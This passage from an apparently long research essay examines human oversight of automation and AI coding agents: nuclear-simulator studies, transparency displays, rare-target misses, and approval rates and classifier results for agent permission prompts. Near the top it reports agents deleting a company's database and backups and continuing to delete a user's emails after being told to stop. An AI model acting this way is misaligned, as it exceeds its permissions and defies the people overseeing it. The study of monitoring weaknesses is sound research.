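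Other categories describe what the overseer could not do, so they are better treated as conditions of the experiment. One agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Another kept deleting a user's emails after she had repeatedly told it to stop. Researchers could reproduce these conditions by making some actions very fast or by delaying the stop command's effect. For the category "failure goes undetected", they can seed the kind of error that was missed, but they cannot seed the failure to detect it. One such error, which affected more than 170 applications, was a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones.

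Wang and colleagues warn that their incident counts describe what people reported, not how common each failure is in use. Among the 242 incidents in which agents had high autonomy, 91 involved boundary violations and 38 involved undetected failures. Undetected failures could easily be the more common of the two, since somebody has to discover one before it can enter a database.

The company therefore needs to measure its own failure rates. Suppose experienced developers carefully check 400 randomly chosen tasks from the past month and find 20 failures, or 5 percent. Twelve are logic errors, six are unrequested changes, and two violate explicit limits. The developers will have missed some errors, so these figures are minimums. They find no deleted databases, but with only 400 tasks checked, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, or 15 a month. The researchers should test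 such disasters separately instead of leaving them out.

At a failure rate of 5 percent, a session of 20 tasks would contain one failure on average, so the researchers will probably include more and correct for this afterwards. Suppose participants catch 30 percent of the logic errors, 60 percent of the unrequested changes and 80 percent of the violated limits. If the experiment contains equal numbers of each, the average is 57 percent. If each type is weighted by how often it happens at the company, the average is 44 percent. Weighting corrects for the mix of failures, but not for any extra vigilance participants develop from seeing failures so often.

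The remaining step is to make the cues in the microworld as informative as they are at work. One developer in the interviews said that agents tend to go astray after 30 minutes or an hour. This shows that the developer relies on run length as a cue, but not that the cue is valid. The company can check its validity by correlating long runs with failure. If 10 of the 20 failed tasks and 38 of the 380 sound ones ran for more than half an hour, the correlation is about 0.27.

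A developer who inspects only the long runs would look at 48 of the 400 tasks, or 12 percent, and could find at most half of the failures. The same developer would seem careless in an experiment where a random 12 percent of tasks ran long, because the long runs would include only about 12 percent of the failures. If all the failed tasks ran long and none of the sound ones did, the developer would reach every failure and seem excellent.

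Researchers should reproduce how often failed and sound tasks run long, rather than the correlation between failure and long runs, because the correlation also depends on how common failures are. If half of the tasks in the experiment fail, half of the failed tasks and a tenth of the sound ones should still run long, even though this raises the correlation to 0.44.

Finally, the researchers can compare how developers behave in the experiment and at work. If developers open almost every changed file in the experiment but only a third at work, the simulation has not reproduced the job, however carefully the researchers chose the tasks. The researchers might have to add other work or lengthen the session.

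All of this describes one company, and a hospital would need a different sample. The hospital would still know from the procedure to compare its tasks, failures, frequencies and cues. The Brunswik Society (2022) sees a similar advantage in Brunswik's insistence on naming the variables in the environment, because this shows which generalisations an experiment permits.

### When the match expires

The sample also goes out of date. Suppose the company installs a new version of the agent that works for more than half an hour on half of all tasks, whether or not it fails. A long run then no longer predicts failure, and an experiment that still treats it as a useful cue represents an agent the company has stopped using. The interviews with the 17 developers may already be out of date in a similar way. Dhanorkar and colleagues published them in June 2026, about ten months after the last interview,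 and longer tasks could have made monitoring more important in the meantime.

Some parts of the match between a microworld and real work probably go out of date faster than others. An update can quickly change how often an agent fails and which cues predict failure, but deleting a file without a backup will remain irreversible, and people will still need time to read. Researchers should therefore report the agent's version, its permissions, the usual length of its tasks and the date of the check. After an update, the company could repeat the check of 400 tasks and rerun the experiment only if the failures or cues had changed substantially.

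Another approach is to study agents before they exist. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue that researchers should run experiments on future technology while there is still time to influence its design and regulation. By the time a technology's effects are obvious, habits and institutions have formed around it and are hard to change. Experiments tend to lose validity as the world changes, but these should gain it if the technology arrives as expected.

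The method's tools range from written descriptions and mock apps to virtual reality. Researchers have also had a person secretly play the part of a machine that nobody could yet build. A microworld suits the method well because a scripted fire-fighting agent can be faster or more reliable than any real one, and participants can oversee it instead of imagining how they would.

That helps with one of the three threats Rahwan and colleagues identify, that people today may not behave as future users will. It helps less with the other two. Researchers may be wrong about the technology, as they were some 20 years ago when they asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities. Society may also change, as when COVID-19 made people more willing to accept care robots. An oversight experiment could similarly prepare people for failures that future agents don't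 make, or assume that one person will watch each agent when companies end up assigning fifty agents to each person.

The evidence that the method works is thin. Rahwan and colleagues point to earlier experiments on self-driving cars and on cooperation with machines, which became relevant when the technology advanced. But they do not compare the experiments' predictions with what people later did. They also chose their examples with hindsight and acknowledge that this scattered literature is hard to review systematically.

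They advise choosing technology that is almost ready (at least a small prototype), changes of moderate size and effects that appear quickly. By this standard, an experiment could reasonably test whether overseers notice the mistakes of an agent that is somewhat faster than today's, but it could not show whether anyone would still be able to recognise a mistake after ten years of relying on such agents.

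Researchers can also avoid relying on a single forecast by testing a new screen with agents that differ in how fast they work, how often they fail, and how clearly they show signs of trouble. A screen that helps with all of them is more likely to help with next year's agent. If it helps only with slow agents, the company knows to check the next version's speed before installing it.

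## Laboratory findings retested with professional operators

Studies conducted mostly with students doing simplified tasks found that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, and that people supervise automation better when they can see what it is doing. Researchers have retested both findings with nuclear operators in full-scope simulators. Neither carried over fully, and researchers disagree about why.

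### More automation and worse failures

An automated system can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a simulated forest, it could show where the fires are, predict which village is in danger, recommend sending a truck there, or send the truck itself. The degree of automation rises as the system takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage. Many researchers expect a highly automated system to help people more while it works but leave them less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

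In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of them wrote the meta-analysis with another researcher. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so for each experiment the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and ranked people's results with each. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. Tau is +1 if the measured result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

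| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation for routine work has the strongest support. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments and rose in two. The result for workload just missed statistical significance.

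These averages don't measure how much performance changed. The researchers gave two versions different ranks only if people's results with them differed significantly. If people did worse only with the most automated of three versions, tau would be −0.82 whether they were two seconds or two minutes slower.

The trade-off looked strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to select an action. Tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured the latter, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. This comparison matters most for oversight because AI agents choose their own actions.

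Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. These four experiments alone show little sign of a trade-off, but only one, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown. That is too little evidence to tell whether professionals avoid the trade-off or are affected as much as students.

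### Eight crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect using data from licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, whose designers had not planned it as a test of the effect.

Eight three-person crews used a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures. They carried out the steps by hand in one condition, and the system automated progressively more of the work in the other three. Each crew worked under all four conditions, with a different version of the scenario each time.

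Every run began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. Sixteen pilot valves were supposed to open and close, but one failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The crew could fix this by closing a second valve, called a block valve.

The researchers then introduced another disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, which activated the relief system again. A crew that did not close the block valve quickly risked a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble again.

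The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or well the crews dealt with the failure, or on their workload. Their situation awareness appeared to rise with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

The evidence that awareness rose is weaker than it first appears. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier presentation of the results by Jamieson and Skraaning, gave an effect size of 0.30, or 30 percent of the relevant variation, for a steady upward trend across the four conditions. The test for any difference between the conditions was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the published statistics imply that such differences explained about 11 percent of the variation. The analysis also seems to have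 treated 22 operators as independent, although members of the same crew had gone through the same events.

### The five objections

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the study. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The first objection was that the plant had failed, not the assistant. In the meta-analysis, failure meant that the automation broke down and people had to do its work. An assistant that still works might help a crew manage a broken valve, and might help more if it does more. Jamieson and Skraaning later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that this definition of failure is too narrow, and the stuck valve did prevent their automation from continuing. The experiment was therefore a reasonable test of how crews cope when automation reaches a situation it cannot handle. But the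 objection still holds against any broader conclusion, because no crew had to notice that the assistant had skipped a step or given a wrong instruction. Overseers of AI agents often have to catch such mistakes.

Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the study also had no measure of routine performance. This objection is also valid, because the experiment measured only one side of the trade-off. Even that side was hard to classify, since Jamieson and Skraaning had listed the same experiment's performance result under routine work in the table accompanying their earlier criticism of the meta-analysis.

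Jamieson and Skraaning reported on another experiment from 2002, in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. People did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and automation had no significant effect on how they handled failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

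Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each run, operators rated the importance of eight process measurements, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have defended the method, arguing that freezing the simulation to ask questions disrupts the work and that experienced operators keep track of such information as events unfold. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as errors.

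These are good reasons to choose a practical measure, but they do not show that the ratings captured what operators knew when the valve stuck. The objection therefore undermines the claim that awareness rose with automation, though it is not evidence that awareness fell.

The fourth objection concerned the small number of crews. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large. For example, if the change in response time between conditions has a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews, the average slowdown would have to be about 70 seconds.

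Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70), and they estimated the statistical power of this analysis at 94 percent. That largely answers the objection for effects as big as the one they assumed, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, which could still matter in a nuclear plant. An estimate of the largest slowdown compatible with the data would be more useful to a designer than a p-value.

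Adding scenarios also cannot make later failures as surprising as the first. Every run in the original experiment contained a stuck relief valve, so a crew could be unprepared only in its first run. With eight crews and four conditions, that leaves about two unprepared crews per condition. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the crews did not simply learn the solution and differed widely in whether and when they closed the block valve. The later runs were evidently still difficult, but the crews may have been expecting trouble.

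The last objection was that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. As automation increased, they reported more difficulty working with it and felt more out of the loop. These effects were statistically clearer than the rise in situation awareness, and Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack effect is not a prediction about how operators feel, and that the operators may have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar.

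The objection refutes the original claim that the results gave the lumberjack effect no support at all. But people's ratings of themselves can differ from their performance. A crew that feels out of the loop may still respond in time, and many confident programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had missed a defect. The ratings justify looking harder for a loss of performance, but they cannot replace evidence of one.

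The exchange leaves open whether professional crews cope worse with a highly automated assistant when the assistant fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is unsettled whether the effect applies to complex work. In an exploratory Halden study from 2009, automation started up a whole plant, and operators helped it when something failed. Experts examined 17 occasions when operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not dropped as expected. The study did not vary the degree of automation, so it could not show whether less automation would have been better.

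Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which ran the Halden project, has continued to work on the question. IFE's *EHPRG May 2025 detailed program* (2024) lists a talk by Skraaning on a second experiment on how operators respond to systemic failures, such as automation acting on bad data.

### Showing operators what automation is doing

If people lose track of highly automated systems, a natural remedy is to show them what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers call this transparency, but engineers also use the word for automation that works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which its designers deliberately kept out of sight, with disastrous results.

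*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation. In some, participants checked an agent's proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission. In others, they supervised an agent and could take over, or only watched it. Participants generally did better with more transparent automation, often judging proposals more accurately or responding faster. Only two experiments found that the extra information increased mental workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues considered the evidence promising for people who check proposals or supervise agents.

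The review gives weaker evidence that transparency helps professionals. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, and only four used experts, who in two of those studies were ordinary car drivers. The findings on situation awareness were mixed and depended partly on the measure. In one experiment, awareness improved on a test that paused the task to question participants, but not on participants' ratings of their own awareness.

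Almost half of the studies based their displays on the same model, which divides transparency into three levels. The first covers the agent's current state and goals, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues examined tests of this model and found that researchers had put different information at the same level, even within one laboratory. Two teams may therefore get different results from "level 2" displays because their displays showed different information.

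*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), the only nuclear study in the review, reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The first two dealt with automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that hold a pressure steady and interlocks that prevent unsafe actions. In the third, an agent carried out the plant's start-up procedures. The table combines the paper's account with details from van de Merwe and colleagues.

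| | Component-level automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Agent that carried out procedures (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| What operators did | Ran the plant and responded to faults | Watched the agent run the plant and stepped in when it was interrupted |
| How they saw the automation's activity | Beside the components on their usual displays, on dedicated displays and through spoken messages | On two additional displays with the agent's past, current and planned actions |
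| Performance | Faster responses, and better detection of problems and achievement of goals | No clear benefit, and fewer problems detected |
| Workload | Lower perceived task complexity | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in the second experiment only | No significant difference |

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency helps with component-level automation, but that designers should be careful about extending it to agents. Their caution is justified, especially because the operators with the agent displays also made fewer checks of their own. They may have watched the agent instead of the plant, or trusted its account too much. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. It made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

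The third experiment is the closest to overseeing an AI agent, but it does not show that transparent agents are useless, because it changed the display and the operators' job as well as the automation. In the first two experiments, operators looking at a valve could see beside it what the automation was doing. In the third, they had to look at a separate screen and work out which part of the plant each action affected. The same information might have helped if it had appeared next to the valves.

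In the first experiment, feedback that covered only the automation's behaviour did not improve awareness. In the second, awareness improved when spoken messages explained what had failed and why. "Transparency" may therefore be too broad a description of what helped, and a designer would want to know whether the explanation or the extra spoken channel made the difference.

### Finding out why a result did not carry over

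Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested students on relatively simple tasks with automation that broke down. The Halden experiment tested licensed crews on a complete plant with a stuck valve, and used an unusual measure of awareness. Its results may differ from the laboratory results because of the people, the system, the failure, the measure or several of these at once. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one and holding the others constant.

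The choice of measure is the easiest explanation to check because researchers can use two measures in the same experiment. Operators could rate the importance of the process measurements after every run, and researchers could freeze half of the runs to ask them what state the valves were in. If the ratings rose with automation but knowledge of the valves fell, the choice of measure would explain the disagreement about awareness.

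Researchers could test whether the type of failure matters by keeping the same crews, simulator and procedures and adding a run in which the assistant itself makes a mistake. Suppose crews take four minutes to deal with a stuck valve at both low and high degrees of automation. When the assistant skips a step, they take five minutes at the low degree and eight at the high one. The first objection by Wickens and colleagues would then explain why the original experiment found no loss of performance. If high automation made no difference with either failure, the researchers would need another explanation.

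To study how the operators themselves affect the results, researchers could give students and licensed operators the same small simulated plant and the same faulty assistant. Park and colleagues made this comparison with the Rancor microworld, but without an assistant. Besides differing in knowledge, students in experiments often work alone, while operators work in crews whose members can notice each other's mistakes. If single operators fell behind as automation increased but crews did not, teamwork would be protecting them. A company that assigns one person to an AI agent could not count on that protection.

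The system is the hardest to isolate because a real plant has many kinds of automation that switch on and off as the work changes. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six scenarios from a 1998 Halden experiment by their degree of automation, using records of how many automatic devices had acted and for how long. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on how they combined the figures. Researchers would do better to vary one function, such as who carries out a procedure step, and keep the rest of the plant the same. They could then repeat the comparison in a simplified plant with the same operators, assistant and failure.

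Experiments that change one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, operators might handle a stuck valve better than students because they have trained for it, but do no better when an assistant skips a step. An experiment that compared the two groups only on the valve would suggest that experience protects people from the effects of automation. Testing both groups on both failures would show that experience helps only with the failure the operators had practised.

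## From simulated approvals to AI agents in use

Many developers now supervise coding agents, which often stop before running a command and ask the user to approve it. The decision takes a few seconds and looks much the same in a simulation as at work, so it is useful for testing whether simulated results hold in real use. A browser game, a controlled study and usage data each give a different impression of how well people make this decision.

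### A game, a study and everyday use

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduces the game, which came out in 2026. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, and the page tells them that they are "the last line of defense". Some commands are routine, such as running a program's tests, while others would destroy files or send passwords to a stranger's server. When a player makes a mistake, the game freezes for a couple of seconds.

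In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's author analysed over 40,000 plays. Players made about 409,000 decisions, roughly one every six seconds. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45 percent refused to let the agent delete a folder of build output, which developers often clear before rebuilding a program. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

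The controlled study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The change affected only the displayed text, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked the command. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

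Anthropic also published figures from everyday use. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval.

| | Browser game | Anthropic's study | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Anyone who found the game online | Paid professional testers | Claude Code users |
| What they knew | Some commands were threats | They were taking part in an evaluation | They were doing their own work |
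| Time pressure | 60 seconds, with a penalty for mistakes | No reported time limit | Their own deadlines |
| Dangerous commands | About 34 percent | One per session | Unknown |
| What they could lose | Points | Nothing of their own | Their own files, passwords and time |
| Result | Missed about a third of threats | Missed 86 percent | Approved 97 percent of prompts |

### What rarity explains

An obvious explanation for the gap between the players and the testers is that threats were common in the game and rare in the study. Psychologists have good evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people in that experiment missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained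 one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 inserted cases in a laboratory session, where cancer was present in half the cases, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

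In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them (in signal detection theory, c rises) and do not consistently get worse at telling them from other things (d′ stays about the same). The average shift in c was large (1.8 standard deviations) and did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

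These results give a rough estimate of how much rarity could explain. In z-scores, the scale used to compute d′, the hit rate fell by 0.95 in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues and by 0.65 in the mammography study. If the hit rate of the game's players had fallen by the same amounts from about 66 percent, they would still have caught 30 to 41 percent of threats, more than the 13.6 percent that the testers caught.

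Extreme rarity may have a stronger effect. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A drop that large would more than account for the gap between the players and the testers. But one dangerous command among 50 prompts is a rate of 2 percent, above the 1 percent threshold, and the rarest items in the phone game may also have been harder to recognise.

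The two studies themselves contain better evidence that rarity is not the only cause. Testers who saw the dangerous command early blocked it only about 17 percent of the time, although they had seen too few prompts to learn from the session that such commands were rare. In the game, where threats were equally common for everyone, players missed 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands but 64.7 percent of the threats in the most deceptive prompt. This 53-point difference is as large as the gap between the game and the study.

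### The other differences

The instructions probably mattered a lot. People in visual search experiments know what they are looking for, and Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that targets would be rare. The game's players also knew to look for threats. Nobody told Anthropic's testers to do so, and many of them may have seen the prompts as an obstacle to finishing the coding task rather than a safety check.

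The testers should have had an advantage over the players, who had only about six seconds per command. The testers' commands should also have been easier to judge, since Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, whereas the prompt that fooled most players was "npm run analyze". This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. Almost two-thirds of players approved the command, even though they could read the script just above the prompt.

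At work, the overseer may not see the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command from a prompt that did not show what the command would do. A test made up of such commands would mostly measure what the screen hides, while one made up of obvious threats would mostly measure whether people read the prompt.

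The effect of higher stakes is hard to predict. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them, and developers might be more careful with their own passwords. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 201 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, those 65 reported approving without close review more often than the others did. These results are self-reported, and developers of critical systems may worry less about a single approval because they have other safeguards.

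The players also learned of each mistake immediately, while the testers approved the command and carried on. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision makes people even more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because they repeatedly learn that nothing was there. Feedback in the game would have had the opposite effect, since players repeatedly learned that threats were common.

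A microworld could separate some of these causes. Researchers could give four groups similar commands, with no time limit and no feedback. Threats would make up one in three commands for two groups and one in 50 for the other two. One group in each pair would be told to look for them. If the groups told about the threats caught most of them at both frequencies, the instructions would be the main cause.

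Some misses may also be slips that people would correct if they could. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool among other objects. When tools appeared in 2 percent of the images, people who could not change their answers missed 31 percent of the tools. People who could reverse their previous answer missed 10 percent, because they often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. A coding agent could wait a few seconds after each approval so that the user could cancel it. This would help only people who had read the command, though. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also cite other work in which a chance to correct answers did not help with more difficult searches.

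### Long watches

The testers performed worse as their sessions went on. Psychologists call a decline over time in people's ability to detect targets a vigilance decrement. Researchers first observed it in radar operators during the Second World War, in 30-minute sessions, according to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*.

Evidence from real work is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement but only four earlier ones conducted at work, with mixed results. In one, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another, which mixed simulated data into live air traffic, found no decline among 16 operators.

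Studies of baggage screeners also disagree. CASRA (2018), a research centre for aviation security, describes a study at airport checkpoints in which the hit rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes of high workload and then declined faster. But Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no decline among screeners who inspected simulated baggage for an hour, whether or not they took breaks. European Union rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, later tested longer screening periods in a four-month field study. Summarising the results, CASRA (2023) considers 30 to 40 minutes feasible if screeners can stop when their concentration fades.

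These results would not lead one to expect a fall from 17 to 5 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that screeners are there to find threats, while permission prompts interrupt people doing something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews research on security warnings, which shows that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. This habituation depends on the number of prompts, so a developer who gets 50 prompts in ten minutes may habituate more than one who gets ten in an hour.

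The fall may also be partly an artefact. Anthropic does not explain how researchers chose when each tester would see the dangerous command. If testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the group that saw the command late would contain more careless people from the start. Researchers could rule this out by choosing the prompt number at random for each tester before the session begins.

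### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate of 97 percent may mean that many users click without reading, as Anthropic suggests, but it does not measure how many dangerous commands they miss. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. One overseer blocks all five, along with 25 safe commands. Another approves all five and blocks 30 safe commands because they would have done the task differently. Both overseers approve 97 percent of prompts.

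An approval rate can show that a person missed dangerous commands only if such commands are fairly common. If 50 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, someone who blocked only 30 must have missed at least 20. Nobody has published what share of Claude Code's permission prompts are for dangerous commands, but it is presumably far below 5 percent.

The prompts also cover only part of what the agent does. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The approval rate therefore probably underrepresents the people who find prompts most tiresome.

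The 39 percent rejection rate for plans has the same limitation, because it does not measure how many bad plans users accepted. People may also reject a plan because it made them think of something better. Still, the rate is evidence against the idea that these users approve whatever the agent proposes. It fits the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers put effort into planning and little into monitoring. Among developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. An experiment that measured only approvals would make these developers seem more careless than they are.

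Anthropic was also comparing manual review with its own product, auto mode, in which a classifier checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. Anthropic published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the commands that the testers saw. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

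The company's interest does not make the testers' result wrong, and an outside firm recorded their decisions. But Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the study, so the 89 percent is hard to judge. Anthropic also compared auto mode with typical users clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable baseline for choosing a default setting, but it does not test how well people could do with fewer or clearer prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

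Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users presumably chose the mode themselves, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not keep them safe, but noted that the classifier had missed 11 percent of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

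The change of default will also change the overseer's job, because people will see far fewer prompts and a larger share of those will probably be risky. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The testers were doing a job that many users are giving up, so their result may be a poor guide to how well users handle the remaining prompts.

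### Fictional threats in real baggage

To measure how often people miss failures at work, researchers have to know about the failures that nobody noticed. Airports have a similar problem because hardly any passengers carry bombs. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the scans of real passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent of them.

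Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the messages a screener sees. If the screener reports a projected threat, a message explains that it was fictional. If the screener does not respond in time, a message says that they missed one. If the screener reports a threat when the system has not projected one, a different message appears, since the bag may contain a real weapon.

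The system records how many of the projected threats each screener finds. Many airports in the European Union send screeners with low scores for more training, and the screeners must pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport.

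That figure probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find, because the projections change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback. Later experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and helped mainly with targets that looked like them. A screener who often sees projected guns may therefore become better at finding guns but not unusual explosives.

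Extra targets can also make people readier to raise an alarm. Chen and Howe tested this approach as a possible method for breast screening, using volunteers and simple images. When they raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, people found more of the real targets but probably raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from other things, and advised against a clinical trial.

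### Harmless failures in live work

The mammography study by Evans and colleagues shows how to connect a laboratory test to real work. The researchers gave each inserted case a fictitious name and medical history and kept it out of the hospital's official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was part of the study. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Because the same cases appeared in the clinic and the laboratory, easier cases could not explain the better results in the laboratory.

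The comparison still did not isolate rarity. The published rates imply that d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but rarity usually changes c, not d′. Something else about the clinic, such as interruptions, may have made the cancers harder to find. The combined difference between clinic and laboratory is itself useful to anyone who wants to know how well laboratory results predict performance at work.

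A comparable study of coding agents could follow 100 developers for ten weeks and show each of them about one seeded failure a week among roughly 500 real prompts (these numbers are invented). To simulate a dangerous command, the researchers could change only the prompt's text, as Anthropic did, so that approving it would run the original safe command. To test a hidden defect in the code, the system would put it in a separate copy and remove it before the change reached the shared project.

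The developers would also oversee the same agent in a microworld. Each developer would meet half of the failures at work and the other half in the microworld. The researchers would swap the halves between developers so that every failure appeared in both settings without anyone seeing it twice. Half of the developers would start with the microworld, so that the researchers could check whether one setting made people more alert in the other.

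The researchers could score both settings on the measures described earlier, which are hit rate, false-alarm rate, delay, margin and net benefit. To count false alarms at work, they would need experienced reviewers to check a sample of the real commands that developers blocked, because some may have been dangerous. To estimate the net benefit, they could copy the project at the moment of each seeded failure and let the agent carry out the harmful action in the copy, isolated from real data and the internet.

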